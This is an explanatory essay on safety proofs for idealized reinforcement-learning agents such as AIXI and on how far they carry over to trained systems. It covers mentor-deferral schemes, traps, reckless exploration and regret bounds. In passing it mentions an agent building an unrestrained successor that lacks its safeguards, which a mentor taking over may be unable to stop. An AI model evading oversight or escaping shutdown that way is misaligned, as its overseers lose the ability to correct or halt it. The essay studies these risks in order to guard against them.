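# From theorems about idealized learners to guarantees about implemented AI systems

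## What is an idealized learner, and how does a built system differ from it?

An idealized learner, or idealized agent, is a decision-maker that exists only as a mathematical definition. It learns from experience and acts on what it learns, and it is assumed to have things no computer has, such as unlimited computation or exact probabilities for every world it considers possible. These assumptions let mathematicians prove how the agent will behave, and they have proved that some idealized agents avoid certain catastrophes under stated conditions. An implemented system is a program that runs on a real machine, using numerical weights set by training. Its engineers have to replace each ideal assumption with something a real machine can do, so a proof about an idealized agent does not automatically apply to the system they build.

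### Agents, environments and traps

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent and an environment take turns. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far, and a policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability distribution over actions, after any history. Theorists usually discount later rewards by a factor γ below 1, so a reward s steps ahead counts γ^s times as much as one now. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100. That sum, 1/(1−γ), is the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps ahead that still count significantly toward the total. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total reward divided by the effective horizon, so it lies between 0 and 1 when every reward does.

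Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a small example of what can go wrong. An agent can take action a, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, or action b, which leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the agent does next. In a mirror-image world, a and b swap roles, and the agent does not know which of the two worlds it is in.

Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy, here the best policy for the world it is in. A wrong first action leads to a regret of 100 over a horizon of 100 steps and 1,000 over a horizon of 1,000. If the wrong action lost only one step's reward and left the agent where it was, the regret would be 1 at either horizon, and the information gained would be worth that loss. A trap is a state that makes regret grow in proportion to the horizon, as the zero-reward state does. No strategy is sure to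 avoid the trap in both worlds. Over 100 steps, an agent that takes action a first with probability p has expected regret of at least 100(1−p) in one world and 100p in the other, so its expected regret is at least 50 in one of them, even if it plays perfectly from the second step on.

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a set of weights on its hypotheses before it sees any data. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights to get the posterior. The Bayes-optimal policy maximizes expected value under these weights. Suppose the prior puts 0.9 on the world where a is safe. The Bayes-optimal agent takes a, expecting a value of 0.9, and becomes certain which world it is in after one reward. In the mirror world, it learns that a is unsafe only after taking it, which is too late to help.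 A Bayes-optimal policy does best on average over the agent's own hypotheses, but it can still lead to ruin in the actual world.

The agent has to get the missing information from somewhere other than trial and error. One source is a mentor, a trusted human or policy to which the agent can hand over control. Kosoy's paper uses a mentor, and so does *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), in which the agent yields to the mentor whenever its expected value drops too low.

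Most of these arguments also need realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose the agent considers only the two mirror-image worlds, but action a actually gives reward 1 for fifty steps and 0 afterwards. After one step, its posterior assigns probability 1 to "a is safe", and the next forty-nine steps fit that hypothesis. At step 51 it sees a reward of 0, to which the hypothesis gave probability zero, so Bayes' rule does not define a new posterior.

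### AIXI

The best-known idealized agent goes as far as it can to avoid that embarrassment. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, takes as its hypotheses all the environments that a computer program could generate (strictly, a slightly larger class), gives shorter programs more weight, and plans optimally against the resulting mixture. In one line:

$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a} V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t}\,a), \qquad \xi=\sum_{\nu} 2^{-|\nu|}\,\nu$$

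Here ν ranges over the environments, |ν| is the length in bits of the code that describes ν, and ξ is the weighted mixture. V* is the highest value the agent can expect after history h and action a, under the probabilities given by ξ. The starting weight is about one in a thousand for an environment with a 10-bit description and about one in a million for one with a 20-bit description.

Solomonoff induction, the prediction half of AIXI, is very accurate. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a bound on its mistakes. If a predictor that already knew the truth would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus some multiple of √E. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as the upper limit on a formal measure of intelligence for similar reasons. These results don't make AIXI safe, because it maximizes only its reward signal and, as Ebtekar and Cohen note, whether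 it avoids traps depends on its prior. The safety theorems are about modified versions of AIXI.

No computer can calculate the mixture ξ exactly. The mixture includes programs that loop forever without producing their next output, and because Turing's halting problem is undecidable, no general method can tell these from programs that are merely slow. A computer can approximate the sum for ξ from below by running more programs for longer, but it can't determine how much of the sum is still missing. A prediction is a ratio of two such sums, so its estimate can rise or fall as the computation runs.

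AIXI's choice of action is even harder to compute. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not even limit computable, which means that no program can produce a sequence of guesses guaranteed to settle eventually on AIXI's action. One reason is that deciding whether two actions have exactly equal value can take infinitely long. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best, and that uses a slightly different definition of value, is limit computable. *From AGI to ASI* is therefore right that algorithms can approximate AIXI and improve with more computation. But we can't know in advance when the guesses will settle, or tell afterward that they have.

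### From the theorem to the running program

Turning an agent like this into a working system takes five substitutions, and each introduces a different kind of error. A variant of the two-action example helps distinguish them. Suppose action a always gives a reward of 0.9 per step, while action b gives 1 per step unless it is a trap, in which case it gives 0 forever. If the agent assigns probability q to b being a trap, then b's expected reward per step is 1−q, and an exact agent takes b only when q is below 0.1.

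Exact Bayesian inference keeps a weight for every hypothesis. Practical systems keep only a few hypotheses, sample, or fit a simpler distribution to the posterior, so their probabilities are inaccurate. If the exact q is 0.12 but the approximation gives 0.08, the agent now takes b. Its expected value falls only from 0.90 to 0.88, but its chance of permanent ruin rises from zero to 12%. Some proofs account for this type of error. Kosoy's agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, and the regret bound includes a term proportional to η times the number of hypotheses to cover the resulting error.

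Exact planning compares every course of action over the whole future. At γ = 0.99, covering 99% of the discounted weight takes 459 steps, and with two actions that is about 10^138 sequences. So real planners look a limited distance ahead, or sample. Suppose the trap behind b pays 1 for 59 steps before it closes. A planner that looks 50 steps ahead prefers b even if its probabilities are perfect and it is certain that b is a trap, because the loss comes after the steps it examines. Faster hardware alone will not remove this difficulty. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme, Kosoy points out that when traps are possible, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses. A fast general method would therefore also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known.

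The third and largest substitution replaces an algorithm that somebody wrote down with a trained neural network. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights until its outputs score well on training data, and nobody specifies a posterior or a planner inside it. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes how this leads to error, because training data fix behaviour on only a narrow range of inputs, and infinitely many functions agree there and differ elsewhere. There is also no general assurance that training finds the right function, even when the network could represent it. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy mentions theorems that rule out such an assurance for arbitrary data. The guarantees available for trained systems also tend to hold only on average, which is a problem when the environment contains traps. If a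 network has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error on each decision, and any error is fatal, its chance of surviving a thousand decisions is about 37%.

Machine arithmetic is mostly harmless by comparison, but it can cause problems for AIXI's weights, which halve with every extra bit of description. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit floating-point format is 2^−149. If the weights are stored directly in that format, the weight of any environment whose description is longer than about 19 bytes rounds to exactly zero, and no evidence can then raise it. Programmers avoid this by storing logarithms. Ordinary rounding error remains, and it matters when a rule depends on a sharp comparison, such as a tie between two actions or a threshold for calling the mentor.

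The last assumptions are about the world. Realizability fails because a real environment contains the computer that runs the agent, and often other agents too, and more computation cannot fix this. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice the same way, neither simulation finishes. AIXI has a version of this problem in theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI's hypotheses must be computable in a weak sense that AIXI itself does not satisfy, so a world with a second AIXI in it puts the realizability assumption in doubt. Theorems with a mentor also make assumptions about people. Ebtekar and Cohen assume in their guarantee that the mentors never cause the catastrophe themselves, and concede that the agent might build a successor that lacks its safeguards. When assumptions like these are false, the theorem no longer applies. Approximation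 error does not describe such failures, because it measures the distance between an ideal object and what a machine computes in its place.

### Why prove anything?

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy argues that a proof changes what one has to trust. Without a proof, confidence in a design rests on a chain of plausible steps, any of which may hide an unstated assumption. A proof settles the argument from assumptions to conclusion, so only the assumptions remain in doubt. Kosoy compares this with cryptography. A security proof for a login protocol might assume that the secret is random. A random 128-bit key is one of about 3 × 10^38 possibilities, but if a user picks a birthday instead, an attacker has only 366 days to try. The proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to that user's account. The proof identifies which assumptions somebody has to check in the implementation.

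I think the analogy is sound but makes current AI theory look stronger than it is. Cryptographers rely on a few assumptions that opponents have attacked for decades, and an engineer can inspect how a program generates its keys. The assumptions for a learning agent include realizability, which Kosoy herself regards as false for real agents and is trying to replace.

Kosoy's second argument, which depends less on the proofs being airtight, is that measurements of today's systems are little help in predicting future ones unless a theory explains why the trend should continue. In the interview with Petillo, she describes three ways theory might inform practice: a future theory of deep learning could connect to the theory of agents, researchers could invent new algorithms that come with proofs, or engineers could build systems by analogy with the theory. Her example of building by analogy is deep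 Q-learning, which uses a neural network in place of the table of values in Q-learning, a simpler method with a well-understood theory.

The obvious objection is that present systems are not instances of the algorithms in the theorems, so the theorems prove nothing about them. Even sympathizers grant much of this. Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI, concedes in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* that current reinforcement learning trains a policy with no explicit planning to inspect. In the discussion below that essay, he adds that statements about AIXI will "at best" hold for real systems asymptotically. UK AISI asks for guarantees about agents that can run on frontier hardware, and wants to move beyond theoretical proxies such as Solomonoff inductors.

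Others think the resemblance is closer than it looks. AIXI Labs, a safety organization launched in 2026 to prove results about variants of AIXI and extend them to agents built on language models, holds that today's AI already looks more like AIXI than like textbook reinforcement learning. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) offers preliminary evidence that a form of Solomonoff induction is a reasonable idealization of modern systems, and Ebtekar and Cohen cite work that finds a bias toward simplicity in large neural networks. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) gives a reason for doubt, a dilemma due to the philosopher Sven Neth. When critics object that the theory is incomputable, its defenders point to computable approximations, and when critics object that the prior is arbitrary, defenders point to convergence theorems. They cannot give both answers at once, because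 the theorems apply to the incomputable original and not to the approximations.

I think the most useful distinction comes from a reader's comment under AIXI Labs' announcement. One can plausibly define a sequence of ever stronger agents that converges to something like AIXI, but the commenter sees little reason to believe that the systems companies actually train form such a sequence. Developers use reward as a signal to shape behaviour, mostly over short episodes, whereas AIXI's formalism treats reward as the goal. Even if trained systems shared AIXI's bias toward simple hypotheses, that would not be enough for the safety proofs to apply, because the proofs also rely on how the agent plans and when it gives up control.

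So a trained system's resemblance to an idealized learner is a reason to test whether a theorem's conclusion holds for that system, but it doesn't replace the test. Resolution, another research organization active in 2026, says that ideally one would have a proof of safety before building a superintelligence, but that the world will probably have to settle for much less. How much less depends on the answers to three questions. Does safety degrade gradually as the approximation gets worse, or can an error of four percentage points, as in the example above, eliminate it entirely? Can anyone certify that a particular trained system is close enough to the ideal for the proof to apply? If they often can't, can the theory still constrain what engineers build?

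## Which idealized agents have been proved safe, and under what assumptions?

As the mirror-image worlds showed, an agent that knows nothing about its world cannot be sure of avoiding traps, so a safety proof needs a further assumption. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) sorts earlier work by what is assumed. Most papers assume that the agent can make up for every mistake later, or that it is returned to its starting point at intervals. A smaller group assumes that the agent is told in advance which actions are dangerous, or is given one policy known to be safe. A few let it ask a mentor. The mentor approach requires the least from designers who cannot list the dangers themselves, and it has produced the four agents described below.

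### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen modify AIXI by widening the range of rewards it considers possible. The true environment gives rewards between 0 and 1 at every step, but the agent's prior also allows rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent expects more of the same, so it has little to gain from any change and a great deal to lose.

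At each step the agent computes the value of its best plan under its posterior. If that value is above −1, it takes the plan's first action. Otherwise, it lets a mentor act for that step. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, and expects at most 1 per step otherwise. Its value is then at most 1 − (L+1)p, which falls to −1 when p reaches 2/(L+1). With L = 999, a probability of 1/500 is enough to make the agent defer to the mentor.

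Caution alone would limit the agent to what it already knew, so a second rule makes it explore under supervision. At step t, if no mentor is already in charge, a randomly chosen mentor takes over with probability t^(−1/3) and keeps control for ln t / (6(1−γ)) steps. At γ = 0.99 and t = one billion, a mentor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking over at each step and keeps control for about 345 steps. The stretches get longer so that the agent can see the results of a mentor's strategy, but they start rarely enough that the mentors' share of the time shrinks toward zero. Handovers for safety add little to that share in the long run, because their expected number over the agent's whole life is finite.

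The first main theorem is about capability. It limits the number of steps at which the best mentor, by taking over, would get more value from then on than the agent will, by some fixed margin. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of such steps among the first T grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), for any ε above zero. At a billion steps, T^(2/3) is one million, or 0.1% of the total, but the full bound also contains the cube of L and may take far more steps to become useful.

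This kind of regret is a weaker standard than the one in the two-action example, because it compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's current state. Once the agent has entered the zero-reward state, no mentor could do better from there, so its measured regret stops growing. The capability theorem therefore offers little protection against traps, and safety has to come from the other main result.

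### Why novelty looks dangerous

A universal prior like AIXI's includes spoiled copies of the true environment. A spoiled copy behaves exactly like the original until some event E happens, after which the reward is −L forever. Until E happens, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of experience can increase the agent's confidence in the original relative to the copy.

A spoiled copy has less weight than the original because it needs extra instructions to detect E, and each extra bit halves its weight. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that can read the record of actions, observations and rewards and report whether E has just happened. If K(E) is 20, the spoiled copy has roughly a millionth of the original's weight, up to a constant factor that depends on the programming language.

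A millionth is a small probability, but the loss attached to it is L. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent's value drops to −1 or below as soon as E first happens. The agent can foresee this drop, so a plan worth more than −1 cannot begin with an action that triggers E. This gives Ebtekar and Cohen's corollary that, with L that large, the optimizing policy never triggers E before a mentor does. If E happens anyway, a mentor takes control at once and can shut the agent down.

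Nobody has to write E down, because one choice of L covers every event up to a given complexity, including catastrophes that the designers never thought of. But each additional bit of complexity doubles the L required, and a program that can recognize a real catastrophe in a stream of sensor data is unlikely to be short. Even for a program of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, L would have to exceed 10^301. The corollary also covers only events that a program can determine from the agent's record.

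The protection weakens gradually as precedents for E accumulate. The optimizing policy can bring about the nth occurrence of E only if n·log²(n+1), with the logarithm in base 2, exceeds L·2^(−K(E)−C). If L is 1,000 times the minimum, the policy can't bring about any of the first 36 occurrences. A single risky act by a mentor therefore doesn't allow the agent to copy it, but the agent will eventually be able to do what the mentors do routinely.

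Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several limits. Their agent is incomputable, like AIXI. It avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, so it will not reach an achievement that is easy to describe but beyond every mentor. Even an uneventful moment can cause a handover to a mentor if its position in the record has a short description, such as a power of two. And if the agent has already built an unrestrained successor, a mentor who takes over may be unable to stop it. The corollary would rule out such a successor only if a short enough program could recognize its construction from the record.

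### The pessimistic agent

The Golden Handcuffs agent simplifies an earlier design from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which changed how the agent chooses and left the reward scale alone. That earlier agent ranks its models of the world by posterior weight and takes the highest-ranked ones until their combined weight exceeds a share β of the total, say 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

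To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks for help if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, while the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. They give no rate for either. They point out that a Bayesian agent's confidence in a claim about the whole future, such as "no reward will ever be negative", can grow more slowly than any computable function, which is one difficulty in obtaining a rate. Ebtekar and Cohen obtain rates by working with the near future, which carries most of the weight under discounting.

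The safety proof also uses spoiled copies, which here pay 0 after E. As long as the copy stays among the top models, any plan that triggers E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent picks another plan or asks. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment and c_E is the copy's weight as a fraction of that. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.9999999. The designers do not know w(μ), although Cohen and Hutter suggest raising it by letting the mentor act for a while first. The Golden Handcuffs bound does not depend on it.

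The safety theorem covers events that a program can detect within set limits on time and memory, and the agent's models of the world have similar limits. These limits make it possible to write an algorithm that approximates the agent, but the algorithm is practical only when the class of models is very simple.

One of Cohen and Hutter's examples shows a weakness in their safety guarantee. A mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads pays 1 while tails pays 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it comes to favour heads, and an observer eventually becomes 99% sure that the choices are not those of a fair coin. The mentor alone would probably never have produced such a record. The theorem still holds because it allows the mentor to make the move that completes an event, and with β close enough to 1, the agent probably leaves that move to the mentor. Similarly, a mentor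 who would never start a catastrophe might complete one that the agent had nearly finished. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge the related problem that each mentor inherits the past actions of other policies, and they say that how safe it can remain in that position needs further study.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's agent is much closer to an ordinary program. It has a finite list of N hypotheses about a world with finitely many states and actions, and each hypothesis specifies how the world works and how the mentor behaves. The mentor must be what Kosoy calls ε-sane, meaning that in every state it avoids actions that destroy long-run value and takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε. At ε = 0.01, a mentor may take suboptimal actions almost 99% of the time, as long as none of them destroys long-run value.

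The agent divides time into blocks. At the start of each block, it draws a hypothesis from its posterior and adopts the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it has not yet discarded implies that the mentor would never take that action in the current state. If one does, the agent delegates the step to the mentor and learns from what the mentor does. In the two-action example, each world rules out one of the two actions, so the agent delegates its first move. The mentor takes the safe action, which eliminates the wrong world, so the agent never needs to delegate again.

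Kosoy measures regret against the best policy from the first step onward, so the full loss from falling into a trap counts as regret. Regret as a share of the maximum is at most a constant times (1−γ)^(1/4), so halving the bound requires a horizon 16 times as long. The number of delegations grows roughly as the fourth root of the horizon. The agent also approaches the best possible performance even if its mentor is mediocre, whereas the other three proofs show only that the agent will match its mentor.

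In exchange, the designers have to supply much more, including a complete list of hypotheses with a model of the mentor for each possible world. They must also set the agent's parameters for one particular discount factor. Kosoy gives explicit pseudocode, so the agent is computable. But the constant in the regret bound grows as N^(3/2), which means the list has to stay short.

### Asking for help without a model of the world

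*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that does not use a Bayesian posterior, because computing one is intractable in complex environments. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor for help. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent never observes these probabilities, and its score is their product across rounds.

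Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round makes the problem much harder than ordinary online learning, where only the average loss per round has to go to zero. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe. The mistakes add an average risk of only one in 100,000 per round, but the agent's chance of surviving them all is about one in 23,000. The total added risk therefore has to go to zero, which is the goal Plaut and his co-authors set.

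They assume "local generalization", meaning that the mentor's answer for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. Formally, the loss in safety is at most a constant times the distance between the two inputs. Even under this assumption, they prove that if an agent's rate of asking goes to zero, there are cases where it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe although the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections and sets the safe action in each one independently. The agent cannot ask about most sections, so it has to guess, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

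Safety becomes possible again if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting. One measure of simplicity is VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of two actions. When this is finite and the inputs are not too concentrated, the following algorithm works. The agent keeps a running guess at the mentor's policy. Before taking the action it guesses, it looks for a similar past input where the mentor chose that action. If no such input is close enough, it asks the mentor. Its guesses are rarely wrong, and acting on a wrong one does little harm because the mentor chose the same action on a similar input.

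This first result covers only avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues extended it in 2025 to environments where actions change later states and the agent must also earn reward. The agent and the mentor start from the same state but then act separately, so an agent that falls into a trap incurs a loss at every later step. Over T steps, the agent's losses and the number of questions it asks both grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The central step of the proof shows that an agent that is safe under every admissible pattern of risks must visit roughly the same states as the mentor, and so earn nearly the same reward.

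With ten dimensions the exponent is 21/22, and Plaut and colleagues call such bounds "only barely sublinear". The algorithms are computable but slow. The 2024 version keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the mentor's class. For a class of VC dimension 10 and an accuracy of 0.01, the guaranteed upper limit on the number of policies is about 10^36. Both versions also need exact distances between states. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

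### What the proofs share

| Agent | What the designers supply | What the mentor must do | Computable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Handcuffs (Ebtekar and Cohen) | A universal prior and a large enough L | Never cause the event in question | No |
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | Classes of world and mentor models, and β | Never cause the event in question | Approximately, but very slow |
| Delegative reinforcement learning (Kosoy) | A finite list of worlds, with a mentor model for each | Avoid every trap and sometimes act optimally | Yes, for short lists |
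| Asking for help (Plaut and colleagues) | The class of mentor policies and a measure of distance | Be almost always safe | Yes, but slow |

These mentors only have to act safely when they are given control. They don't have to explain dangers, or even recognize them in the agent's plans. Acting safely is still demanding, because they can be given control at any step, including in situations that the agent created. Plaut, Zhu and Russell bound the agent's risk relative to the mentor's, so a slightly unsafe mentor gives a slightly unsafe agent. They suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no nearly safe mentor exists for it.

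The three Bayesian agents require the true environment to be among their hypotheses, an assumption called realizability. Cohen and Hutter consider it innocuous if the hypotheses include every world that a program could generate, though the problem of worlds that contain the agent itself remains. The asking-for-help agents need no hypotheses about the world, but their form of realizability requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class. They also rely on a measure of distance under which similar situations carry similar risks.

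The proofs also assume that the agent performs its central calculation exactly, whether that is a posterior, a worst case or a distance. Kosoy partly relaxes this assumption by allowing for discarded hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter hope, but do not prove, that tractable approximations of pessimism will keep its benefits. With L at one million, a spoiled copy with a weight of two in a million can stop the Golden Handcuffs agent from acting, but an approximation that keeps only the likeliest hypotheses would discard that copy.

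## When does a guarantee in the limit say anything about finite time?

Cohen and Hutter proved that their pessimistic agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, but the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. Many of the best-known results about idealized agents also lack such a bound. Others do bound the number of steps, which helps only if the bound is small enough to reach in practice.

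### What "eventually" permits

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) uses two definitions of optimality in the limit. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between the best achievable value and its own value shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time shrinks to zero. Both definitions measure the gap from wherever the agent is, so an agent that takes the fatal action in the two-action example counts as optimal from the second step on.

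Learnability is a stricter standard. A class of environments is learnable if some agent's regret per step, measured against the best policy from the first step onward, goes to zero in every environment in the class. Regret now includes the loss from the fatal action, but temporary harm still disappears from the average. Suppose an environment has no traps, and someone modifies a successful learner so that it takes the worst available action for the first trillion steps. Its regret per step may be 1 after a trillion steps, but it falls to about 0.001 after 10^15 steps and still goes to zero. The same argument works for any number in place of a trillion, so both kinds of guarantee are compatible with any amount of early harm.

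A finite-time regret bound gives a maximum regret for each number of steps T, so it limits early harm, but only if that maximum is smaller than the most regret the agent could have anyway. With rewards between 0 and 1, regret over T steps can't exceed T, so a bound of 5T is vacuous.

### Too little exploration, or too much

In prediction, experience eventually corrects a poor prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that changing the programming language behind the prior changes the number of errors Solomonoff induction makes by only a constant. They prove that AIXI has no comparable protection, even though it gives some weight to every computable environment.

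The main example is a "dogmatic" prior, which can be built around any computable policy, such as doing nothing. It includes a world that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture of environments while the agent does nothing, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent does anything else. The prior gives this world 100 times the weight of the usual mixture. The two make identical predictions while the agent does nothing, so doing nothing never lowers this world's 99% probability. The agent therefore values acting at no more than 1/101, or about 0.0099. If the real world gives a reward of 0.02 per step for doing nothing and 1 for pressing a button, the agent never presses the button, however long it runs.

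Leike and Hutter also construct a prior under which an agent with a finite lifetime finds all actions equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third, the Gödel prior, which stops a computable variant of AIXI from taking any action.

These priors are contrived, but an ordinary one can also make an agent stop learning. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always pays 1/2, while a risky one pays 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The prior gives a 50% chance that the date never comes and spreads the rest over all possible dates, favoring early ones. At a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it then assigns probability 102/103 to the date never coming, and another try is worth at most about 0.455.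 So it never tries again, even if the risky action would have paid 1 from step 200 onward.

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent, like Kosoy's, acts for a while on a hypothesis drawn from its posterior. This makes the agent weakly asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues show that in a dangerous world the remedy is worse than the problem. They prove that for any event, such as the agent's own destruction, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose every recognizable opportunity to cause it. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent that could no longer find any way to destroy itself would have lost most of its other options too. They also prove a slightly weaker theorem for weak asymptotic optimality.

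The proof reverses the previous section's construction of spoiled copies. Suppose an agent tries some sequence of actions nine times in a situation that keeps recurring, and never tries it again. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth try and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would have the same experiences there, so it would never make the tenth try and would fall short of the optimum forever. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment therefore has to make the tenth try, and by the same argument the eleventh. If each try has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most about 37% after 1,000 tries and 0.005% after 10,000.

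The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to get near-maximal rewards forever, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that every known asymptotically optimal agent explores this recklessly even when the assumption is false. As a child, one of them suspected that he might be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and didn't test it, but an asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have had to test it despite the low probability.

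This negative result is also about the limit. It gives no bound on when the agent will be destroyed, and an agent could explore so rarely that its hardware would fail first. The theorem shows that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal in a world with traps, because an agent can reach it only by taking every risk that keeps recurring, but it does not show that exploration will soon ruin a practical agent. Cohen and colleagues propose the more modest goal of leaving exploration to a mentor and matching the mentor's performance in the limit.

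### Slow learning without any danger

An agent that takes no risks may still need an extremely long time to become confident of anything. As the previous section mentioned, a Bayesian agent's confidence that no reward will ever be negative can grow more slowly than any computable function. This is because a universal prior includes worlds that run some program in the background and start giving negative rewards when it halts. Such a world keeps its share of the weight until then, and some short programs run for an extremely long time before halting. As the permitted program length increases, the longest running time among programs that halt grows faster than any computable function, so there is no general way to calculate when the agent's doubt will fall to a given level.

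Ebtekar and Cohen avoid this problem by considering only the near future. At each step, the agent assigns some probability to a negative reward s steps later. If real rewards are never negative, the expected sum of these probabilities over the agent's lifetime is at most s·ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment. For a world with a 1,000-bit description and s = 100, the sum is at most about 69,000. Over a billion steps, the average probability is therefore below 0.0001.

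Learning to act well can take much longer than learning to predict well, even when the world is simple and every mistake is reversible. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy describes a game in which an agent types binary digits into a terminal. If the digits match a hidden password, the agent gets a reward of 1 per step for as long as it chooses to stay. If they don't, it has to start again. With a 40-digit password, describing this world takes little more than 40 bits, and an agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in about 80 steps. But an agent that doesn't know it needs about 550 billion guesses on average, or 22 trillion keystrokes, and each extra digit slightly more than doubles the number of keystrokes.

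Kosoy had hoped for a regret bound that depends only on fixed powers of a world's description length, its travel time and the number of steps, but the password game rules this out. Kosoy blames how theorists define guarantees rather than the agent, since no other agent could guess the password faster.

### Two bounds with numbers in them

A bound that counts the world's states can accommodate the password game, which has about a trillion of them. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound of this type for an algorithm called UCRL2. It works in a Markov decision process, an environment with a finite list of states where the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. UCRL2 counts what has followed each action in each state, and works out which environments are statistically plausible given those counts. It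 then follows the best policy for the most favourable of them, and recalculates whenever it has doubled its experience of some action in some state. With probability at least 1−δ, its regret after T steps is at most

$$34\,D\,S\,\sqrt{A\,T\,\ln(T/\delta)}$$

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. D is the diameter, which is the expected number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are furthest apart, using the fastest policy.

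For a tiny world with 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, and with δ = 0.05, the bound on average regret is 13,600·√(ln(20T)/T). Average regret cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous for the first 4.7 billion steps. It falls to 0.1 only after about 5.6 × 10^11 steps, which would take almost 18 years at a thousand steps per second. By then the agent has tried each of the 80 combinations of state and action seven billion times on average.

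The number of steps required grows slightly faster than the square of the diameter. If one state takes a million steps to escape, the diameter is at least a million instead of 10, and the number of steps required increases by a factor of more than 10^10. A true trap makes the diameter infinite, so the bound is vacuous however long the learner runs. A better proof would not help, because UCRL2 tries whatever might plausibly turn out well and has no evidence against entering a trap until it has been in one.

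The Golden Handcuffs agent has a capability bound that remains finite when the environment contains traps. Ebtekar and Cohen take the agent's shortfall in value compared with its best mentor at each step, square it, and bound the expected sum over T steps. One of the bound's five terms is 6(L+1)²T^(2/3), where −L is the lowest reward that the agent considers possible. Dividing by T gives this term's contribution to the average:

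$$\frac{6\,(L+1)^2}{T^{1/3}}$$

If L is 2^20, or about a million, this contribution alone stays above 1 until T reaches 2.9 × 10^38, so the bound is vacuous at least until then. It stays above 0.01, which corresponds to a steady shortfall of 0.1, until T reaches 2.9 × 10^44. At a billion steps per second, reaching that T would take about 10^28 years.

A smaller L would shorten the wait but reduce the protection. The required number of steps grows as the sixth power of L. Each extra bit of complexity covered doubles L, so it multiplies the number of steps by 64. For an event that takes a 1,000-bit program to recognize, the capability bound would still be vacuous after 10^1800 steps.

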